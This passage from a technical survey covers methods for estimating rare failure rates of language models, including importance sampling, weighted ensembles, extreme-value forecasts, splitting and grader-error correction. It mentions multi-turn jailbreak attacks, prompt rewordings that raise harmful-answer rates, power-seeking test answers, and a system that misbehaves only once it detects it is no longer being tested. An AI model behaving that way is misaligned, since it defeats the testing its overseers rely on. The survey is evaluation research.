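| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 190 | 36 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | 183 | 39 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |

A tester could therefore skip the trained model and look for clean prompts that resemble failing ones. Prompt length isn't a reliable guide, since it helped with Gemma but not with Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between methods could be due to chance, and a smaller experiment on another benchmark had too few hidden failures to show whether ranking helped.

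Random selection is also a fairly weak alternative to ranking. Running every clean Qwen prompt 15 more times takes about as many runs as running a tenth of them 150 times, and it has a 14% chance of exposing a prompt that fails 1% of the time. Running a random tenth has only a 7.8% chance, and running the ranked tenth has about a 20% chance if the ranking works equally well for such prompts. For a prompt that fails 5% of the time, running every prompt 15 more times has a 54% chance, compared with about 25% for the ranked tenth. Ranking is therefore most useful for the rarer failures.

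Nearly three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked below the top tenth, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. The tester also can't estimate the whole benchmark's failure rate from the selected prompts, because the tester chose them for being likely to fail.

The grader, GPT-4o-mini, adds uncertainty. One of the researchers labeled 200 answers without seeing the grader's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 80% of them. The grader missed 24% of the answers the researcher considered failures, and 19% of the answers it flagged were acceptable to the researcher. It had flagged almost half of this sample, a far larger share than in the main tests, so these figures don't show how often it flags ordinary safe answers.

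If the grader wrongly flagged one in 1,000 safe answers, about 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail at least once over 150 runs. False alarms can't be that common across all of Gemma's prompts, since its figure is 3.8%. Still, some hidden failures may be grading errors, and the ranking may partly pick out prompts that confuse the grader.

### Making rare answers more common

Repetition becomes expensive when an input fails only once in 10,000 answers. Importance sampling can reduce the cost if the tester applies it to the answers instead of the inputs. Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. For a single request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

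$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the altered model's answers, $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the original and altered models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

The weights can be calculated because a model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word in turn, so small differences between the original and altered models multiply. If the altered model is 5% less likely than the original to produce each word of a 200-word answer, the answer's weight is about 28,500. Angell and colleagues alter the model by changing its internal activations while it runs, and they choose a version that makes harmful answers more common without differing too much from the original.

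They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests from their repetition experiment. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000, and put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. In a separate test on flattery and invented facts, the advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

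These savings come from tests on small open-weight models that answered a single message without reasoning first. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The comparison doesn't count the answers used to choose the altered version, and it excludes requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure. The method also estimates the rates of some much rarer failures, including one of 5 in a trillion, but ordinary sampling can't confirm these estimates.

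Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning roughly the same. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. They confirmed the general pattern by sampling 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording. Someone looking for failures may find more by varying the wording than by repeating the same prompt.

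When estimating an overall failure rate, even perfect estimates for each input would not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of inputs. In the clinic example, knowing the exact elicitation probabilities of 100 random inputs would reduce the standard error only from 0.076 to 0.070 percentage points. Running 10,000 inputs once each gives a standard error of 0.032 percentage points.

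### When the altered model misses some kinds of failure

An altered model has to do more than fail often, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show by splitting the variance into two parts. If a share $r$ of the altered model's answers are failures, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

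The first term gets smaller as failures become more common. The $\chi^2$ in the second term measures how unevenly the altered model raises the probabilities of different failing answers, and it is zero if they all rise by the same factor.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The altered model produces the first kind of failure in 1 in 10 answers, but the second in only 1 in 100,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model has a 99.5% chance of missing the second kind, in which case the estimated failure rate is about half the true rate. If the second kind appears once, its weight of 5 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The estimate's variance is about two and a half times that of ordinary sampling, even though the altered model fails 1,000 times as often. A tester who sees only the first kind has no sign that anything is missing, as with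 a skewed sample of inputs.

#### Iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues create the altered model by training a copy of the original, guided by a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. A penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few failing answers. The method does not need examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is very rare.

They tested it on over 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For the simplest kind of event, the presence of particular tokens (words or parts of words), it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling when the probability was below 1 in 10 million, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 answers from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were off by no more than a factor that averaged about 16.

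The guiding signal determines which failures the method can find. Suppose the tester wants to know how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A signal that responds to any delete command would include these failures, along with harmless attempts that the grader can later reject. But if the signal responds to only one command, it could miss failures in which the agent deletes data some other way, and the penalty can't recover them. The researchers tested the method on two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and on events whose true probabilities they could check, so it's unclear how well it would work on dangerous behaviour by a large agent.

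#### Weighted ensembles

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses more of the budget on answers with promising openings. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea from physics simulations. The model begins many answers at once, and the tester pauses it every few words to sort the unfinished answers into groups. The tester copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting how much each answer counts so that each group's expected contribution stays the same.

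Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to become harmful. Together they represent 1% of the probability. The tester can replace them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduce the other 990 answers to 500, each with a weight of 0.00198. If five of the copies end in failure, they add 0.0001 to the estimated probability of failure.

The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but bad groups can make it less precise than ordinary sampling. In a test on toxic stories, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping needed half as many answers as ordinary sampling. It used the model's internal representations early in each story and the grader's score later. Grouping by the grader's score alone needed 2.6 times as many answers as ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words of a story give the grader little to judge. Random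 groups needed over five times as many.

Liu and colleagues also retested Angell's method on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. The method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for weighted ensembles. This is weak evidence against Angell's method, because the retest seems to have used a badly chosen alteration. In two of the three cases, the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original did.

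A clearer advantage of weighted ensembles is that the tester can reuse the answers after widening the definition of failure. In one experiment, counting milder content as toxic raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The best weighted ensemble gave an estimate of 28.5 without generating any new answers, while the answers from Angell's method gave an estimate of 12.1. The altered model had concentrated on the original kind of failure and rarely produced the kinds added later.

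#### ALE for fine-tuned models

Developers often want to know how much further training has reduced a particular failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reverse and exaggerate the change that training made to the model's word probabilities until the failure is common. They then estimate how often the failure occurs in the real model before and after training.

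ALE can reweight the amplified model's answers, but its main estimate comes from extrapolation. Let $\alpha$ be the amount of amplification, with 0 for the model before training and −1 for the model after it. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a straight line, the rate at another value $\beta$ is

$$\hat P(\beta) = \hat P(\alpha)\,e^{(\beta-\alpha)s}$$

where $s$ is the slope of that line. Measuring $s$ would normally require failure rates at several values of $\alpha$. ALE gets it from one batch by calculating how quickly the log-probability of each failing answer changes with $\alpha$ and averaging the results.

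The experiments used Qwen3-8B on short coding tasks. In one, the model had to compare two secret tokens without the time taken revealing anything about them, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test. Directly measuring its failure rates before and after training took several hundred thousand answers. ALE graded 1,024 answers per batch, and 37 of its 41 estimates across all tasks were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

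ALE saves more grading than computation, because it first generates many ungraded answers to decide how much to amplify. On the short expressions, it generated 50,200 answers and needed 14,300 of them graded, while a version of Angell's method generated 56,100 and needed all of them graded. However, the version of Angell's method was somewhat more accurate, with a median error of 1.19 compared with ALE's 1.36.

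Extrapolation was more useful when the model wrote longer programs that could fail in several ways. On one task, none of the trained model's failing programs appeared among the amplified model's failures. Reweighting's estimate was about one eightieth of the measured failure rate, while extrapolation's was 1.3 times the measured rate. But extrapolation also made large errors, including one estimate five times too high and another about eight times too low. It assumes the line stays straight all the way to the real model, which the tester can't confirm from the amplified answers alone.

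| Method | What the tester needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (Angell) | Model internals and examples of the behaviour | The altered model rarely produces some kinds of failure |
| Iterative unalignment | Ability to train the model and a signal related to the failure | The signal ignores some kinds of failure |
| Weighted ensembles | Ability to pause and copy answers, and a way to group them | The groups don't separate promising answers from the rest |
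| ALE | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | The failure rate doesn't follow the assumed line |

A tester who can only send prompts to a finished product usually has to rely on repeated runs. If the aim is only to learn which inputs can fail, the tester can save runs by moving on from an input as soon as it fails. The share of failing runs is then a biased estimate of that input's elicitation probability, because the number of runs depends on the results.

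## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

If a test of 1,000 random inputs finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, by the rule of three, but it could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. To narrow this down, the tester needs to know how close each input came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measure this with elicitation probabilities, the chance that each input produces a dangerous answer. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in deployment. For example, if the riskiest of 100 test inputs has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the test will probably find no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 inputs may well include one with a much higher chance.

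### A line through the highest scores

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, with natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Rank the scores and note what share of inputs reach each one. The highest of 1,000 scores stands for roughly the top 1 in 1,000 inputs, and the second highest for the top 2 in 1,000.
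4. Fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithms of their shares, then extend it to rarer inputs.

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, the line is $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer inputs reach higher scores. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that 1 in $n$ inputs exceeds. Then

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

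and the matching elicitation probability is $e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$. The original paper has $\log n - b$ in place of $\log n + b$, apparently a sign slip.

Suppose the slope is −6 and the top 1 in 100 inputs have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0006. Since $-\log 0.0006$ is 7.42, the score at that point is $-\log 7.42$, or −2.00. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 100,000 raises $\log n$ by 6.91, so the score rises by $6.91/6 = 1.15$, to −0.85. Converting back gives a probability of about 0.10. The riskiest of 100,000 inputs would then cause a failure about one time in ten. (With the sign as printed, the same line would put the top 1 in 100 at 0.97 instead of the measured 0.0006.)

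With only ten points, the slope can easily be off by a third. A slope of −4 would have given a forecast of 0.27, and −8 would have given 0.04.

The same line gives both measures from the opening section. Behavior frequency with a cutoff of one half is the share of inputs at which the line reaches $p = 0.5$, here about 1 in 150 million. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, is much higher over 100,000 uses. If the line is right, the riskiest 1% of inputs alone would cause about three failures on average, so the chance of at least one is over 95%, even though the worst of the 100,000 inputs would probably fail only a tenth of the time.

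The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random numbers approximately follows one of three kinds of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

$$S(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $x$ is large. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope $-1/\beta$. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores behave this way. They argue by analogy with scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with more training, and then check how well the forecasts work.

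### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. They mostly measured the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without sampling any answers. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

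| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line, in powers of ten | Average error of the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. Forecasts that are too low give the developer false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

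The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

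Part of that improvement comes from how the probabilities were measured. With 100 answers per prompt, the smallest estimate above zero is 1%, which leaves much less room for error than probabilities of one in a billion. An input that never fails in the sample gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no finite score. Fitting the line requires ten inputs with finite scores, so a tester who can only sample answers must already have seen failures on at least ten inputs. Forecasting from a test with no failures requires access to the model's word probabilities or a method such as importance sampling over outputs.

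In an experiment on ordinary use, the researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants with various jobs and personalities, and measured how often each led Claude to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.19 powers of ten, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. Another experiment used forecasts to decide whether a cheap or an expensive model should write attack prompts. Using the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the choice changed the result by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

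All these tests rely on the test and deployment inputs coming from the same distribution. In the main experiment, a single set of instructions produced both, but real attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail, and users find new uses for a product. The deployments were also at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sets, so it's unclear how accurate the line remains when extrapolated to billions of queries.

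### When the test misses a dangerous kind of input

In the main test, the forecasts were too high about twice as often as they were too low. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this tendency to the shares that the method assigns to the top scores. In a test of 100 inputs, the method assigns the highest score a share of 1 in 101. The true share varies from test to test and averages about 1 in 179 on the line's logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score has almost no such bias. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the extended line is usually too high.

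*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, describes this bias as favourable to safety. But the size of the bias depends on the number of scores, how far the forecast extends and the shape of the tail, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't consider it a reliable safety margin. A tester can remove the average bias, but not the random error, by assigning slightly different shares.

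The forecast can also be far too low, because the test set may lack a rare kind of input on which the system often fails. The clinic's chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 20% of questions about cold remedies, which make up 1 in 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing none of these questions, in which case no one could detect the error from the test results. If the line through the other conversations forecasts that the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 conversations will be 0.001, the forecast is 200 times too low, because those conversations will include about ten cold-remedy questions, with an elicitation probability of 0.2.

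This happens with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts from WildChat that its creators had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all of them. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 test prompts gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment of 2,050 prompts, only eight times as many.

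A better way of fitting the line won't help if a model's behaviour on common inputs has little to do with its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose *forecastability training*, which trains the model until the line predicts accurately. At each step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

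A model's failures can become easier to forecast because they become more likely. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by ignoring any part of an adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk. It also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

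The researchers tested the method on a small model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks on the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to leak less. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Forecastability training did no better there than ordinary training until the researchers also corrected the forecasts for their average error.

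On the toxic WildChat prompts, early attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, or the typical error by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Forecastability training works only on kinds of input that the developer has already collected. To learn that cold-remedy questions break the pattern, the developer needs some of them in the training set, and it may then be simpler to test them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the training may be most useful to a developer who has to make the same kind of forecast repeatedly from small samples.

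### Searching for failures or extrapolating from the model's internals

Forecasts from elicitation probabilities use only what the model might output, but a developer can also look at the calculations inside the model. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two ways of doing this. One searches for inputs that cause a failure, and the other estimates the failure rate without finding any such inputs.

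The experiments used very small language models with one, two or four layers, and defined a failure as the model ranking one particular token as the most likely next one. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from a fixed list, such as English words in random order. This artificial setting made it possible to measure the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Only tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 were kept as targets. Each method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

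The search methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They calculate which tokens would push the model towards the target and draw those tokens more often. One version treats each position in the input separately. Another starts with a whole input and changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

The main extrapolation method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, records the model's internal activations just before the model outputs a token. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 real inputs, this produces over 4 billion artificial activations. The method then counts how many would lead to the target token.

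For example, suppose an output appears only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for 1 in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the output has a probability of 1 in 100 million and will almost certainly not appear in 65,000 runs. But each condition will hold in about six or seven of those runs, and combining the parts produces the output at about the right rate. If one condition makes the other 50 times as likely, however, the true probability is 50 times the estimate. Two parts can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other in this way.

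Both search methods did better than the decomposition, which did better than fitting a bell curve to the target token's score. The search that treats positions separately was better on smaller models, and the one that changes whole inputs was better on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Searching can't measure a failure rate, though, when failing inputs are too hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate that a random input has a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of producing it. Similarly, an AI system might behave badly only after seeing a signal that it is no longer being tested. If the tester never guessed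 the signal, a method that has to find a failing input would give an estimated failure rate of zero.

ARC hopes developers will eventually be able to apply this kind of estimate to a very broad distribution that gives at least a small probability to any input the system might receive, and train the system to lower the estimate. But on models with at most four layers, the decomposition did worse than a fairly simple search, and more advanced search methods might have widened the gap.

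### Multiplying the probabilities of successive levels

*Splitting* methods reach a rare failure through a series of less rare events. The tester needs a score $s$ that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ counts as failure. Then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

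The tester draws a random sample of inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and copies them to restore the original number. The lowest score kept becomes the current level. The tester then changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting changes that take it below that level, and repeats the process. If 1 in 10 inputs from each round reaches the next level, five levels are enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. The weighted ensembles in the previous section apply a similar idea to unfinished answers.

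With 20,000 samples per level, splitting takes about 100,000 samples to measure a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with about 10 million without splitting. But errors in the levels' estimates multiply. If each estimate is 20% too high, their product is about 2.5 times too high after five levels and over five times too high after nine.

Splitting is hard to apply to text because changing one word can completely alter the meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu instead apply it to the model's internal activations, which can change by tiny amounts. Their splitting score is the gap between the model's score for the target token and its score for the strongest competing token. To keep the altered activations realistic, they fit a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and favour changes that keep the activations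 likely under it.

They tried this on Wu and Hilton's models and inputs and found less bias than with the decomposition, though the errors varied more from one target token to another. The fitted distribution still treats different parts of the activation as independent, which may be wrong in the tails. Splitting can also produce an activation that no text would cause, in which case the estimate includes failures that can't happen.

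### Choosing how to score the estimates

Whether splitting is the best of these methods depends on how the tester scores the errors. Ordinary squared error is nearly useless for tiny probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of zero has an almost perfect squared error, even though it hides the failure completely. Let $p$ be the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate. Wu and Hilton used the penalty

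$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two. It is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because the search methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. A tester facing a real rare failure can't make that adjustment, since the true probability is what they are trying to find.

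Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that doesn't require it:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes equal ratios count almost equally at any probability, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to be too low than too high. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the penalties for an error of a factor of ten are:

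| Setting | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (squared error, rescaled) | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $\alpha = 2$ (Wu and Hilton's penalty) | 6.7 | 1.4 |

For each setting, the honest estimate has the lowest expected penalty, so deliberately exaggerating can't improve a method's expected score. But a method that tends to overestimate will do better when underestimates are penalized more heavily. With $\alpha = 1.5$, splitting did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as the decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha = 2$, the decomposition overtook splitting because the decomposition tends to overestimate.

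A developer deciding whether to release a system should probably use a setting that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, since missing a catastrophic failure is much worse than delaying a release. Someone choosing which of a hundred possible failures to investigate may prefer the symmetric setting, because false alarms would take up time needed for real failures. Researchers have to choose the setting before comparing methods, or they could pick whichever one favours their own.

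Very small differences between methods also mean little here. At a failure probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four failures, so the value treated as the true probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

### Estimating risk for a population with some attackers

Most of these methods don't specify who is using the system. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model would break its safety rules if a given share $\eta$ of its users were attackers. It uses splitting, but learns the score from examples. It takes the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether answers are safe, and scores each answer by its position along the direction in which the activations vary most.

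A high score is only a stand-in for an actual violation, so the researchers correct for the difference. If $A$ is the event that the score passes a chosen level and $T$ is a true violation, then

$$P(T) = P(A)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

where a high score counts as an alarm when calculating precision and recall. If 1 in 10,000 answers scores high, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated rate of violations is 0.8 in 10,000.

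The researchers had one language model attack Llama-3.1-8B for up to 20 turns, rewriting its request as it went. For attacker shares between 0.1% and 10%, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate to within a few percent. With a different kind of attack, the average error was about 42%, but it fell to 2.9% after the researchers measured precision and recall again on the new attack. A tester would therefore need labelled examples of each new attack before trusting the estimate.

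This problem also probably doesn't need a special method for rare events. Wang and colleagues assume that ordinary users cause almost no violations, so the overall rate is the attacker share $\eta$ times the attackers' success rate. The attacks succeeded in roughly 5% to 25% of turns, a rate that is easy to measure. If the success rate is 10%, about 900 independent attacks would give a standard error of a tenth of that value, and multiplying by an attacker share of 0.1% gives 1 violation in 10,000 turns. The researchers calculated their reference values this way.

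Splitting would be more useful if ordinary users' violations mattered and were too rare to measure directly. In the same example, a violation in 1 of 10,000 ordinary turns would double the total. The attacker share is also an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

Under certain assumptions, SCARCE's splitting estimate has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 20 times the true probability. This guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which is the more dangerous error and the one a developer would need to bound before declaring a system safe.

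### From small models to deployed systems

The evidence for these methods is weaker for failures that are more like the ones developers worry about. Wu and Hilton's experiments, and Parulekar and Liu's, have reliable true values because the inputs are random strings and the failure is a single token. Neither the inputs nor the failure is realistic. As ARC points out, a developer who feared one particular token could just block it. But an agent that deletes a database does so through a long series of actions, and no single activation determines whether that happens, so it isn't clear what the decomposition or splitting would work on.

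ARC suggests using another language model to generate realistic inputs and a judge model to define the failure. This would make the problem more relevant, but every run would take more compute and the true failure rates would be harder to obtain. Dorman and colleagues study complete answers instead of single tokens. They chose a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, partly so that they could draw millions of samples. Among other things, they asked how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They expect that applying such methods to commercial models will take wide collaboration and substantial technical work.

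The evidence for carrying over is strongest for forecasts from elicitation probabilities, because Jones and colleagues tested them on commercial models and on behaviour that matters. The main reason for caution is that the forecasts did fairly well when one set of instructions had generated all the prompts, but were consistently too low on the toxic prompts that real people had written. Those results involve different models and measures of failure, so the comparison isn't exact, but real use probably contains more unusual kinds of input than an automatic prompt generator produces.

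A developer can check the method on their own data before relying on it. With 10,000 measured inputs, they can fit the line to a random 1,000 and see how well it predicts the highest scores among the other 9,000. Repeating this with different random splits shows how much the forecast depends on which inputs are in the small set. Poor predictions are a good reason not to extend the line to a billion uses, but good ones are only mildly reassuring, because the check can't account for a kind of input that is missing from all 10,000.

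## Grading the results when failures are rare

Well-chosen inputs are of little use if the grader makes mistakes more often than the system fails. Suppose a test of the clinic's chatbot produces 100,000 answers, and 10 of them are dangerous. The grader has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so on average its results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 9 | 1 |
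| Harmless answers | 100 | 99,890 |

A tester who counts every flag as a failure gets a rate of 109 per 100,000, about 11 times the true rate. If the developer fixed every dangerous answer, the grader would still flag about 100 answers per 100,000, so the measured rate would fall by only 8%.

As with the judges in ScopeJudge, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common failures are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a failure rate of 8%. If 8% of answers were dangerous here, nearly 99% of this grader's flags would be correct, instead of about 8%.

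A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned records of AI agents' work for flaws in the tests themselves, such as an answer left where the agent could read it. The scanners' false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 16%. Even at 3%, a grader would flag about 3,000 harmless answers in the chatbot test.

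### Correcting for known errors

A tester who knows how often the grader errs can correct for it. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the grader's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of answers it flags is then

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as graders. In the example it gives

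$$\frac{0.00109-0.00100}{0.9-0.001} \approx 0.0001$$

or 10 per 100,000, which is correct. But if the tester believes that the false-alarm rate is 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the estimate is

$$\frac{0.00109-0.00110}{0.9-0.0011} \approx -0.00001$$

or about −1 per 100,000, which is impossible. An error in recall does much less harm. Using 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 10 to 11.

Measuring the grader's false-alarm rate precisely enough takes so many labels that using the grader becomes pointless. To get a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, half the difference between 0.10% and 0.11%, people would have to label about 400,000 harmless answers. The corrected failure rate would still have a standard error of over 5 per 100,000. If people instead labelled 400,000 random answers and counted the dangerous ones, the standard error would be about 1.6 per 100,000.

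Even when both error rates are known exactly, the number of false alarms varies by about 10 between tests of this size, which is as large as the number of real failures. The corrected estimate would fall below zero in about 18% of such tests.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking $J$, the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate, before trusting a corrected estimate. The variance of the correction grows in proportion to $1/J^2$, so a low $J$ makes the estimate less precise. But here the estimate is nearly useless even though $J$ is high, at 0.899. For rare failures, comparing the false-alarm rate with the expected failure rate is more informative.

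The grader's error rates may also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions, using other language models as graders. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying error rates measured on one model's answers to both models could make the less accurate model seem more accurate, with an interval that made the wrong result look certain.

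When failures are rare, a much smaller change in the grader's false-alarm rate is enough to mislead a tester. Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives 5 dangerous answers per 100,000 instead of 10, but its style raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. A tester who still corrects for a rate of 0.10% will estimate 16 dangerous answers per 100,000 and conclude that the chatbot has become worse.

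### Having people check the flags

The tester can avoid most of this by having people check every flagged answer. In the example, they read 109 answers, confirm 9 as dangerous and reject the rest. False alarms no longer affect the result, and the tester knows the test contained at least 9 failures. Dividing 9 by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of 10 failures. If recall is known only to be between 60% and 95%, the estimate is between 9.5 and 15, which is much better than a range that includes negative numbers.

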